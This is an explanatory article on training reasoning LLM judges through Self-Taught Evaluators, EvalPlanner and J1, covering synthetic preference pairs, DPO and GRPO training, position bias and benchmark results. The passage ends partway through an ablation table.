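# Tianlu Wang's work on reasoning judge models: EvalPlanner and J1

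## What judge models do and how Self-Taught Evaluators trained one

EvalPlanner and J1 are methods for training a language model to reason in writing before it judges other language models' answers. FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, published both in 2025. Both build on Self-Taught Evaluators, a 2024 method from the same laboratory, and use its recipe to produce most of their training data.

A judge model, or LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that reads an instruction and one or more answers, then chooses the better answer or scores each one. During training, a judge can act as a reward model, meaning that its decisions guide a new model toward better answers. After training, a judge can replace human raters in comparing the new model with competing models. It can also pick the best of several candidate answers while a system is in use.

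The older kind of reward model outputs only a number. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers make one by copying a language model and training the copy on preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same instruction, a better one (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). Training fits the scores so that the probability of answer 1 beating answer 2 equals exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A one-point lead therefore corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. A generative reward model instead writes a reasoning trace, a passage that works through the comparison, and then gives its verdict. Writing the trace takes computing time, but a person can read it, and it lets the model check a calculation before giving the verdict.

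### Why the training data is scarce

Developers have usually trained both kinds on human preference labels. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for seeking an alternative. Labels are expensive, because someone has to read both answers, and for code or mathematics that person has to be an expert. They also become outdated, because raters compared answers from older models, while a judge has to compare better answers from newer ones. The labels are also somewhat noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for several older preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because the raters disagreed with one another.

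Written reasoning for judgments is even scarcer. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in the EvalPlanner paper, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, that human judgments come without the steps that led to them, so a judge model has no human reasoning to imitate. In all three papers, the model instead writes its own reasoning, and training favours the reasoning that ends in the right verdict. This requires knowing the right verdict, and Self-Taught Evaluators introduced a cheap way to get it.

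Tianlu Wang is the first author of *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the last of five authors of *EvalPlanner*, and the second of seven authors of *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Jason Weston and Xian Li also co-wrote all three papers.

### Making a worse answer by changing the question

The recipe produces synthetic preference pairs, whose labels follow from how the answers came about. For each instruction it runs as follows.

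1. A language model answers the instruction in the normal way. This becomes the chosen answer.
2. The model then writes a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original.
3. It writes a good answer to the modified instruction.
4. That second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original instruction.

A single prompt covers steps 2 and 3. The two answers appear in random order in the training data so that the judge cannot learn to favour a position.

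Whitehouse and colleagues give an example of such a pair. The original question places a table, a bag and a box in a line and asks whether three conditions can all hold: the bag stands left of the table, the box stands right of the table, and the box stands left of the bag. The first two conditions give the order bag, table, box, which the third contradicts, so the chosen answer correctly concludes that the situation is impossible. The modified question keeps the objects and the first condition but changes the other two: the box now stands left of the table and right of the bag. The order bag, box, table satisfies all three conditions. The rejected answer therefore concludes "possible", which is correct for the modified question but wrong for the original.

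The rejected answer is fluent, orderly and a sound answer to the modified instruction, so a judge cannot dismiss it for looking bad. Wang and colleagues compared this method with asking a model for a deliberately bad answer. Judges trained on the deliberately bad answers scored 80.7 on RewardBench, against 83.8 for those trained on the modified-instruction data. *EvoLM* (2026) still builds some of its pairs by having a model answer a different, inferred question.

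One weakness of the labels is that nobody checks them. In the three-objects pair, a judge could reach the right verdict without solving the puzzle, by noticing that the rejected answer restates premises the user never gave. Sometimes the modification changes too little. In another training example from Wang and colleagues, the user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. One answer gives a "percentage difference" of 35% and the other a "percentage increase" of 35%, with the same arithmetic. In its trace, the judge gives both full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, then prefers the first for its slightly more specific wording. The verdict matches the label, but it is hard to see what a judge should learn from this example.

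### The training loop

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They used a model called Mixtral to sort the prompts by category and kept the 20,582 it classed as reasoning, which they expected to be hard. Mixtral also wrote both answers for each prompt. Training started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the seed model.

In each round, the current judge produces 15 judgments of every pair, each with a reasoning trace and a verdict. The team discards the judgments whose verdict disagrees with the label and keeps one of the rest at random. If none remain, the team drops the pair. It then balances the data so that "A is better" and "B is better" occur equally often, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the selected traces and verdicts.

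Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original Llama model, so only the data carries over from one round to the next. A better judge gets more pairs right, which gives the next round a larger set of traces. Wang and colleagues describe this as a kind of automatic curriculum.

The judge was only partly self-taught. Mixtral wrote the judgments for the first round, and only later rounds used the Llama judge's own. When Llama wrote both the answers and the judgments from the start, the first round reached 81.4 on RewardBench instead of 83.9. The method doesn't need people to compare answers, but people had written the instructions. The method also assumes a seed model that already judges reasonably well and roughly shares human preferences.

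### Five benchmarks for judges

Testing a judge requires pairs with labels that people trust. Five benchmarks recur in the EvalPlanner and J1 papers.

- RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and subtly different instructions), Safety, and Reasoning, which covers mathematics and buggy code.
- PPE, or Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests agreement with people and the ability to spot correct answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 16,038 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, of which the later papers use about 10,200; scoring leaves out ties. The other part takes five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, from each of 2,555 prompts with checkable results, or roughly 12,700 pairs.
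- RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices a small error and ignores polish. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, wrote three chosen and three rejected answers for each of 1,327 prompts, in styles running from terse to long and formatted. That allows nine comparisons per prompt, though Whitehouse and colleagues list the benchmark at about 4,000 samples.
- JudgeBench tests factual and logical correctness on hard questions. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built 350 pairs from GPT-4o's right and wrong answers: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.
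- FollowBenchEval, which Saha and colleagues built for EvalPlanner, has 205 pairs. The instructions carry up to five constraints, such as a word limit, and only one of the two answers meets them all.

The two papers report accuracy on RewardBench, PPE and RM-Bench with the answers in a single random order. For JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, they report position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that guesses at random gets 50% under the first rule and 25% under the second, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

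The stricter rule exists because of position bias, a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the answers swap places. Wang and colleagues' final judge had this bias even though the answers were randomly ordered in training. It scored 91.1 on RewardBench when the better answer always came second and 85.5 when the better answer always came first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested newer models by measuring how far the first-placed answer's share of wins differed from one half, and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent judgments on a set of text summaries, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second in both orders.

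### What the 2024 judge achieved

Besides RewardBench, Wang and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, measuring agreement with human votes on chatbot answers, and on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. Each row below shows a model fine-tuned directly from the same seed model.

| Round | RewardBench accuracy | MT-Bench agreement with humans | HelpSteer2 position-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
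| Seed | 75.4 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 60.6 |

The RewardBench gain is large, and most of it comes in the first round. It is slightly smaller than it looks, though. The seed's score of 75.4 matches Lambert and colleagues' table, which also counts a group of older test sets at half weight. The plain average of the seed's four category scores is about 76, which makes the like-for-like gain 12 points. Training the same seed model in the same way on human labels from HelpSteer2 gave 87.0 at best, so on this test the synthetic labels did at least as well as the human ones. A scalar reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 labels scored slightly higher than either, at 88.8.

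The gain is uneven across categories. Chat Hard rose from 58.9 to 84.2 and Safety from 69.2 to 91.5, while Reasoning rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, although every training prompt came from the reasoning category. Chat Hard probably improved partly because its test data resembles the training data. By Lambert and colleagues' breakdown, 226 of its 456 pairs come from subsets whose makers used similar prompts to create the comparison, a method close to the one that produced the training set. This resemblance cannot explain all of the gain, since Safety has no such subset and improved almost as much.

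Agreement with humans on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8 to 78.9, and dipped below the seed model's score in round 4. GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, scored 79.1, so there may have been little room to improve. Another likely reason is that training on the synthetic labels mostly teaches a judge to check whether an answer fits the instruction, whereas people choosing between two answers that both fit also rely on taste. Scores on HelpSteer2, which also uses human ratings, rose modestly, by about four points.

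All of these results are from 2024. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on RewardBench as now close to saturation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2*.

### Two limits that the later papers address

The training loop discards reasoning traces that end in the wrong verdict. If nine of the 15 judgments of a pair are right, training uses one of the nine, and the six wrong ones, which show how the judge errs, go unused. If all 15 are wrong, the loop drops the pair, so the judge doesn't train on the hardest pairs until it can already judge them correctly. The loop can also keep poor reasoning, because a judge guessing at random between two verdicts would almost always be right at least once in 15 tries. EvalPlanner and J1 train on both right and wrong verdicts, which lets them penalise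 reasoning that usually fails.

The other limit is that a fixed prompt sets the form of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues used the standard MT-Bench judging prompt for every instruction, so they always told the judge to compare the responses, give a short explanation, and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge has some freedom (in the percentage example it made up a five-part scoring scheme), but the training does not include a search for better ways to organise the evaluation. Saha and colleagues argue that this matters because tasks differ. Judging an essay means weighing several partly subjective criteria, while judging a mathematical solution means checking each step, and writing a new prompt by hand for every kind of task does not scale.

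## EvalPlanner: writing an evaluation plan, then following it

EvalPlanner lets the judge choose the form of its own reasoning. For each instruction, the judge writes a list of steps for judging answers to it, works through those steps with the two answers in hand, and gives its verdict. Saha and colleagues call these parts the evaluation plan (z), the execution (e) and the final verdict (y). For an instruction x with answers a and b, they write the probability of a verdict as

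p(y | x, a, b) = Σ p(z | x) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(y | e, z, x, a, b)

where the sum runs over every possible plan and execution. Nobody computes this sum, because there are far too many possible traces. The formula is useful for showing what each part may depend on. The execution depends on the plan and the answers, and the verdict depends on everything before it, but the plan depends only on the instruction.

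The prompt for drafting plans gives the seed model the user's question but not the two answers. It asks for a plan for assessing answers to that question, which may include a worked reference answer where that would help. Saha and colleagues wanted the plan to describe how to evaluate the answers without starting to evaluate them. A model that had already seen both answers could pick a favourite and then write criteria to suit it. A separate prompt then gives the same model the question, both answers and the plan, and tells it to follow the plan step by step.

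However, only the seed model writes its plans without seeing the answers. The trained judge has learned to imitate those plans, but it receives the question and both answers together, in the same MT-Bench prompt that Wang and colleagues used, and writes the plan, execution and verdict in one pass. For the trained judge, the first factor in the formula should therefore be p(z | x, a, b).

### The French pub

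Saha and colleagues illustrate the format with a small extraction task. A short text describes a French pub called The Phoenix, which has a low customer rating, welcomes children, costs more than 30 dollars and is by the river near a hotel. The user asks for only two attributes, name and eatType, in a set format. Answer A gives the name, eatType, location and price range. Answer B gives only the name, "The Phoenix", and the eatType, "pub".

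The judge's plan has three steps: check that the answer includes the requested attributes, check their values against the text, and check for missing or extra information. The plan also contains a reference answer, which gives the eatType as "French pub". Following the plan, the judge finds at step 1 that answer A has four attributes where the user wanted two, and that answer B matches the request. At step 2 it faults both answers for leaving out "French". At step 3 it counts the location and price range against answer A, and then gives its verdict for B.

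The verdict is right, but the complaint about "French" is doubtful. The eatType is the kind of place, so "pub" seems a complete answer. The mistake began in the plan's reference answer, and the execution repeated it. It did no harm here because both answers said "pub". If only one had said "French pub", the same plan could have led the judge to prefer that answer for a bad reason. Training would still count this trace as good because it checks only the verdict.

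Plans for other tasks look quite different. For a geometry question about a triangle inscribed in a circle, the judge solves the problem inside the plan and gets 76 degrees, so the execution can start from a known result. For a request for a discriminatory joke about disabled people, the plan lists criteria such as respect, sets a five-point scale and includes a sample refusal.

For a Python function that splits a string into groups of balanced brackets, the plan lists test inputs with their expected outputs. The judge can't run code, so when it follows the plan it has to work out in text what the function would return. The plan also requires an error when the brackets don't balance, although the user had said that they always would. A correct function could lose marks for not raising that error.

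### From answer pairs to pairs of traces

The training set has 21,729 preference pairs, which the paper rounds to 22K. Of these, 17,588 are altered-instruction pairs on WildChat prompts, with answers reused from Self-Taught Evaluators. The other 4,141 use questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A Mixtral model wrote several solutions to each question. A solution with the correct final answer became the chosen one, and a solution with a wrong final answer became the rejected one. These labels are more reliable than the WildChat labels because they are based on known answers, although a solution can still reach the right answer through faulty steps.

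For each instruction, the model writes five plans and executes each one eight times, four with the answers in one order and four with the order swapped. This gives 40 traces per instruction. A trace counts as correct if its verdict matches the label.

The next step pairs correct traces with incorrect ones that share the same plan and answer order. Under Saha and colleagues' dataset formula, every correct execution in such a group is paired with every incorrect one. If three of the four executions are correct, there are three pairs. An even split gives four pairs, the maximum. If all four are correct or all four are incorrect, there are no pairs.

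Training on these pairs therefore concentrates on comparisons where the judge's verdict varies. This is sensible, since there is little to gain from comparisons it always gets right, but it limits how much the training can reduce position bias. Saha and colleagues include both answer orders so that the judge learns to give the same verdict in each. But if a judge always prefers whichever answer comes first, all four executions are right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. Neither order contains a mixture of right and wrong executions, so the formula produces no pair. This stage of training can correct a judge that leans toward one position, but not one that always chooses it.

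### The training sequence

Training has three stages and starts from an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Saha and colleagues ran the whole procedure on both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3.

1. The team takes 5,000 instructions, half from WildChat and half from MATH, and has the seed model write the plans and executions. It picks one correct trace at random for each instruction and fine-tunes the seed model to reproduce it. This mainly teaches the format.
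2. Starting from the fine-tuned model, the team applies DPO to the pairs of correct and incorrect traces from the same 5,000 instructions.
3. The updated model writes new traces for the remaining instructions, roughly 17,000, and the team applies DPO again. To get the plans, it samples whole traces from the updated model and cuts the plans out. The same model then writes fresh executions for each plan.

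Each stage continues from the model the previous stage produced, unlike the rounds of Self-Taught Evaluators. Saha and colleagues use new instructions in the third stage because they assume traces from the older model are worse.

### The DPO loss

DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The usual procedure at the time was to train a reward model on preference pairs and then use reinforcement learning to make a language model score well on it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward model, which turns the whole procedure into one loss function. For a chosen text c and a rejected text r, the loss is

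loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r)) ] )

Here π(c) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to text c given the prompt, and π₀(c) is the probability assigned by a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before DPO began. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

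This is the formula for a scalar reward model, but with a different score. A text's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training. At the start, both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability of the chosen text has increased by 10 relative to that of the rejected text, the scores differ by one point, the implied preference is 73%, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

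The loss depends only on the gap between the two texts, so DPO doesn't have to make the chosen text more likely in absolute terms. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs that differ by a single token (a word or piece of a word) in the middle and finds that one DPO step will probably lower the probability of both texts.

### Does DPO improve the plans?

Saha and colleagues say DPO teaches the model to contrast correct and incorrect traces "that vary in both the plan and the execution", and the abstract of their published paper describes EvalPlanner as optimising over plans and executions. The dataset formula as written does not support this, because it only pairs traces that share the same plan.

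The reason follows from the loss. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a trace is the probability of its plan times the probability of the rest given that plan. For a correct trace (z, e⁺, y⁺) and an incorrect trace (z, e⁻, y⁻), this gives

log π(z, e⁺, y⁺) = log π(z) + log π(e⁺, y⁺ | z)

log π(z, e⁻, y⁻) = log π(z) + log π(e⁻, y⁻ | z)

The loss subtracts one line from the other, and log π(z) disappears. The same happens with the reference model's probabilities. What remains is

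loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(e⁺, y⁺ | z) / π₀(e⁺, y⁺ | z)) − log(π(e⁻, y⁻ | z) / π₀(e⁻, y⁻ | z)) ] )

Doubling the model's probability of writing this plan, with nothing else changed, would leave the loss the same. DPO on such pairs teaches the judge to carry out a given plan well, but it gives no direct signal that one plan is better than another.

The cancellation is a general property of DPO. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives it for structured data records, where the chosen and rejected versions often begin with the same text. The tokens before the first difference drop out of the update, even when the model is unsure of them.

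The argument depends on two details of the training. First, the two traces in each pair must share the same plan, as the formula specifies. If the team's code also paired traces with different plans, as the paper's prose could suggest, the plan terms would not cancel. Second, the loss must be the standard one. Saha and colleagues trained with the fairseq2 library and do not list their β or any changes to the loss. The cancellation is exact under fairseq2's defaults, which its *Preference Optimization* guide gives as β = 0.1, no extra term that rewards the chosen text on its own, and no adjustment for length.

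Training can still change plans indirectly. The same weights produce both the plan and the execution, so an update aimed at one will alter the other, though not necessarily for the better. The fine-tuning stage is more helpful because it favours plans that tend to lead to correct verdicts. It picks a correct trace at random, so a plan with six correct executions out of eight is three times as likely to supply the example as a plan with two. However, it uses only one trace per instruction and happens only once.

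A direct signal of plan quality would require comparing plans with each other. EvalPlanner already collects the data for this, because the share of a plan's eight executions that reach the right verdict is a rough score for the plan. Pairing a correct trace from a high-scoring plan with an incorrect trace from a low-scoring one would keep both plans' probabilities in the loss.

More recent methods reward the planning step separately. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), one model writes a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, from the instruction alone, and a second model uses it to score each answer. The second model stays fixed during reinforcement learning. A well-formed rubric earns a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score, and otherwise 0, so training selects for rubrics that rank the answers correctly. The paper rightly distinguishes this goal from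 fidelity to the task, because a rubric can tell two particular answers apart without describing what a good answer needs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that supervises both how the rubric is written and how each criterion is judged.

### What the ablations measure

Saha and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method at a time. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the seed model, trained it on only 2,500 MATH instructions, and evaluated the results on RewardBench.

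| What varies | Version | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Seed model, no training | 84.0 |
| | Trained to give the verdict only | 86.2 |
| | Fine-tuned on correct traces | 86.8 |
| | Fine-tuned, then DPO | 90.5 |
| Type of plan | List of criteria | 83.9 |
| | List of verification questions | 84.8 |
| | Free plan | 86.8 |
| Traces per instruction | 3 plans, 4 executions each | 88.8 |
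| | 5 plans, 4 executions each | 89.3 |
| | 5 plans, 8 executions each | 90.5 |

Most of the gain comes from DPO. Fine-tuning the model to write plans and executions raises its score only 0.6 points more than training it to give a bare verdict. A RewardBench score in this range has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of test pairs alone, so learning to imitate correct reasoning helped little, if at all. DPO then adds 3.7 points by training the model on the contrast between correct and incorrect reasoning, which, by the derivation above, lies in the executions.

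The table does not show how much the plan contributes to this. That would take a judge trained with DPO on ordinary reasoning traces, with no plan in them, and Saha and colleagues don't report one. (Whitehouse and colleagues later tried a plan-style prompt in J1.)

The comparison between types of plan comes closest to testing whether training improves the plans. Free plans beat lists of criteria by 2.9 points and verification questions by 2.0, and a judge trained on lists of criteria did no better than the untrained seed model. This supports leaving the form of the plan open. But free plans scored 86.8, the same as after fine-tuning alone, so the comparison was probably made before DPO. If so, it shows that the wording of the drafting prompt matters, but not whether training improves the plans.

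More traces per instruction also helped. Going from three plans to five added 0.5 points, and going from four executions to eight added 1.2. The number of training pairs changed too, so the larger gain from executions isn't clear further evidence that they matter most. If the executions split evenly between the two answer orders, the extra plans raise the largest possible number of pairs per instruction from 6 to 10, and the extra executions raise it from 10 to 40.

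The gains also extended beyond mathematics. After training on MATH instructions alone, the judge's score rose from 70.2 to 79.8 on Chat Hard and from 82.8 to 90.1 on Safety. None of this training data came from altered instructions, so the Chat Hard gain can't be due to training pairs that resemble the test pairs, which was a worry with Self-Taught Evaluators. That resemblance may still help, since training on 2,500 WildChat instructions instead gave 82.9 on Chat Hard, three points more than MATH. But WildChat gave only 89.3 on Reasoning, compared with 93.4 for MATH, and the two sources' averages over the four categories are almost equal.

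The full runs combine both sources. With Llama 3.1 as the seed, one round of DPO on the first 5,000 pairs reached 92.3 on RewardBench, and one round on all 22,000 pairs reached only 92.5. Splitting the 22,000 pairs into two rounds, with the updated model writing the traces for the second, reached 93.9.

Saha and colleagues credit the improvement to new instructions with traces from a better model. This is plausible, because the judge makes different mistakes as it improves, and traces from the seed model don't show the new ones. But the team capped training at 1,000 steps, and if the cap applied to each round separately, the improvement could also come from training with DPO for up to twice as long. A second round on traces from the seed model would have separated the two explanations.

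## J1: training a judge's reasoning with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits tasks with checkable results. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one and give a reward if they match. Career advice has no known correct answer, but the recipe for the synthetic pairs fixes in advance which of two responses is better, so a program can compare the judge's verdict, A or B, with that label. Whitehouse and colleagues describe converting verifiable and non-verifiable prompts into one checkable format as their core contribution.

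The reward depends on whether the verdict matches the label, and the label is wrong when the answer to an altered instruction is not actually worse. In those cases, the reward favours traces that reach the wrong verdict.

J1 trains on EvalPlanner's 22,000 pairs. EvalPlanner applied DPO to stored traces, but in J1 the judge writes new traces throughout training and learns from those. J1 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *DeepSeekMath* also tested the value of fresh samples with a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model only on its correct solutions. Solutions from the starting model and from the current model worked about equally well at first, but those from the current model worked better later, when the model had changed more. EvalPlanner's second round of DPO also addressed the problem of outdated traces, but it refreshed them only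 once.

### One GRPO step

For each prompt, meaning an instruction with two answers in a given order, the judge writes five traces. Suppose three verdicts are right and two are wrong, giving rewards of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. Each correct trace gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about +0.82, and each wrong trace gets about −1.22. The update makes the tokens in correct traces more likely and those in wrong traces less likely.

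For each token, GRPO computes ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote the trace. Training then maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the trace's advantage. The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1, which removes the benefit of pushing a token's probability much further in a single update. A KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point, can be subtracted from this. Whitehouse and colleagues used a small one for their 8-billion-parameter judge and none for the 70-billion one.

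Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rarer outcome more weight. If only one trace in five is right, it gets +2.0 and the others get −0.5 each. This weighting helps on hard pairs, although the one correct verdict may have been a lucky guess.

If all five rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this is easy to miss because the loss and accuracy curves still look normal. *ExTra* (2026) notes that if training includes a KL penalty, only that penalty still affects the update. Such a group would only pull J1's 8B judge back toward its starting point.

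Groups whose verdicts all agree become more common as the judge improves. If each verdict is right with probability p, five verdicts all agree with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵, which is 6% when p is 0.5 and 59% when p is 0.9. With 32 traces per group, the probability at 0.9 falls to 3%. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce trained a 7B judge with a variant of GRPO. They found that increasing the number of traces from 16 to 32 raised accuracy on their own reasoning benchmark from 40.9 to 45.0, but increasing it to 64 brought no further gain.

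GRPO also gives a direct training signal about plans, which EvalPlanner's DPO pairs did not, according to the published formula. In J1, each of the five traces begins with its own criteria, and those tokens receive the same advantage as the rest of the trace. If traces that start by working out a reference answer reach the correct verdict more often, training makes that opening more common.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) observes that a reward for the verdict gives every token the same credit and provides no direct supervision at the point where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria. In the example above, every token in a trace with poor criteria and a verdict that was correct only by luck would get +0.82.

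### The rewards and the judge formats

J1 has two main rewards. The correctness reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The consistency reward is 1 only if the judge is right in both answer orders. Each training batch contains both orders of a pair so that the consistency reward can be computed.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges in several formats.

- Pairwise with verdict: the judge reads both answers and chooses A or B.
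- Pairwise with scores: it reads both answers and gives each a score from 0 to 10, in steps as small as 0.1. The higher score wins.
- Pairwise with scores and verdict: it gives both.
- Pointwise: it reads a single answer and scores it from 0 to 10.
- Multitask: one model learns both the pairwise format with scores and the pointwise format.

The training data contains no scores, so the pointwise judge learns from the pairwise labels. It scores the two answers separately, and the reward depends on whether the better answer gets the higher score. This teaches the judge to rank answers to the same instruction, but doesn't give it a consistent scale. Scores of 3.1 and 3.0 get the same reward as scores of 9 and 2, so a 7 on one instruction may not mean the same quality as a 7 on another.

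### Position bias

J1's prompt tells the judge not to let the order of the answers influence it. The 8B judge's results on PPE Correctness, the part of PPE with checkable answers, show how much training adds to the effect of that instruction.

| Training | Accuracy in one order | Position-consistent accuracy | Flipped verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7% |
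| Both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8% |
| Consistency reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders of every pair barely improved consistency here compared with showing it one order at random. The consistency reward did help, but it lowered single-order accuracy by 0.8 points.

The consistency reward also raised the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders from 21.5% to 27.3%. These shares can be calculated from the accuracy figures. Without the reward, the judge was right in 59.2% of cases in one order, 58.4% in the swapped order and 39.1% in both, so it was right in at least one order for 78.5% of pairs and in neither for 21.5%. With the reward, accuracy in the swapped order was 58.2%, and the share wrong in both orders was 27.3%. The reward therefore turned some inconsistent verdicts into consistently correct ones and slightly more into consistently wrong ones.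 Someone who runs a judge in both orders can spot a flipped verdict and set it aside, but can't spot a consistently wrong verdict this way.

The headline 8B judge does not appear to have been trained with the consistency reward. Its published scores, 59.2 on PPE Correctness and 42.0 on JudgeBench, match those of the judge trained on both orders without that reward. The judge trained with it scored 58.4 and 45.4. An earlier version of the paper also labels the 70B judge as trained on both-order data. These two models' scores are therefore not evidence for the consistency reward, even though the poster by Whitehouse and colleagues lists consistency among the rewards that J1 optimises.

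Neither reward can correct a judge that always chooses the first answer, a limitation J1 shares with EvalPlanner's DPO pairs. If each order of the answers forms its own group, as in standard GRPO, such a judge's five traces in a group always earn equal rewards, so their advantages are all zero.

Xu and colleagues addressed this by comparing traces across orders. Their judge writes 16 traces for each order of the two answers, and each trace's advantage is the sum of two terms, one relative to all 32 traces and one relative to the 16 in the same order. If the judge always chooses the first answer, the same-order term is zero, but the term relative to all 32 traces is +1 for correct traces and −1 for wrong ones, so the judge can still learn.

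On JudgeBench, this method raised the judge's position-consistent accuracy from 49.1 to 56.9. Ordinary GRPO on both orders raised it to 51.7 and took twice the training time. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, but the method also beat ordinary GRPO by three points on Xu and colleagues' own set of 1,483 pairs. Without the same-order term, the joint term barely improved the judge.

Learning to reason doesn't always remove position bias. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the answer order moved the accuracy of one reasoning judge, RRM-7B, by 46 points on PPE's instruction-following questions. Newer general-purpose models that haven't been trained to judge also show this bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight of them compare chatbot answers containing advertisements. When the answers were swapped, the models'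 judgments were inconsistent in 31% of cases on average, and in 24% for the most consistent model.

### Scoring one answer at a time

A pointwise judge sees only one answer at a time, so it cannot have position bias, but it can give both answers the same score. The multitask judge, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, can judge both pointwise and pairwise, so the two formats can be compared directly. On PPE Correctness, its pairwise verdicts were right in both orders for 67.0% of pairs and changed with the order for 17.0%. When it scored answers separately, it ranked 70.6% of pairs correctly and tied on 10.5%.

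Whitehouse and colleagues count this as an advantage for pointwise judging, and by their measure it is. But the pointwise format also made more firm errors. It ranked 18.9% of pairs the wrong way round, while the pairwise format was wrong in both orders for 14.0%. If a tie counts as half right, the pointwise format's accuracy is 75.9%, compared with an average of 76.5% over the two orders for the pairwise format. The two seem about equally accurate, and the pointwise format is undecided less often.

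The multitask judge, trained on both formats, scored 2.2 points higher in single-order pairwise accuracy and 1.3 points higher in pointwise accuracy than 32B judges trained on one format. Ties fell from 13.0% to 10.5%, but flipped verdicts rose from 14.5% to 17.0%.

Ties are a weakness of scoring because models tend to reuse a few numbers. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two Gemini models assess 2,046 descriptions of a simulated moon landing. The stronger model gave 731 of them a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs it should have separated were tied. When it ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of those pairs were tied. J1's training discourages ties by giving them no reward. In the 8B pointwise judge, ties on PPE Correctness fell from 25.1% before training to 9.4% after.

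Averaging several scores removes most of the remaining ties. The 70B pointwise judge ranked 65.0% of PPE Correctness pairs correctly with one score per answer and 74.8% with the mean of 32 scores. With single scores, 13.7% of pairs were ties, which all counted as errors. Breaking those ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 71.9%, so about seven points of the roughly ten-point gain could come from breaking ties and the other three from averaging out noise. Accuracy rose most on the coding questions, from 60.7% to 81.9%.

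A majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise 70B judge's score only from 72.9% to 73.7%. The averaged pointwise judge therefore scored slightly higher, but it used 64 traces per pair, 32 for each answer. Pointwise scoring takes fewer traces when there are many candidates. With one trace per judgment, ranking ten answers takes ten traces, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders.

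### Choices that made little difference

Whitehouse and colleagues also varied the reward, output and prompt of the 8B pairwise judge. Each row below changes one thing in the standard version, which gives only a verdict and receives a reward of 1 or 0. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval use position-consistent accuracy.

| Change | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
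|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
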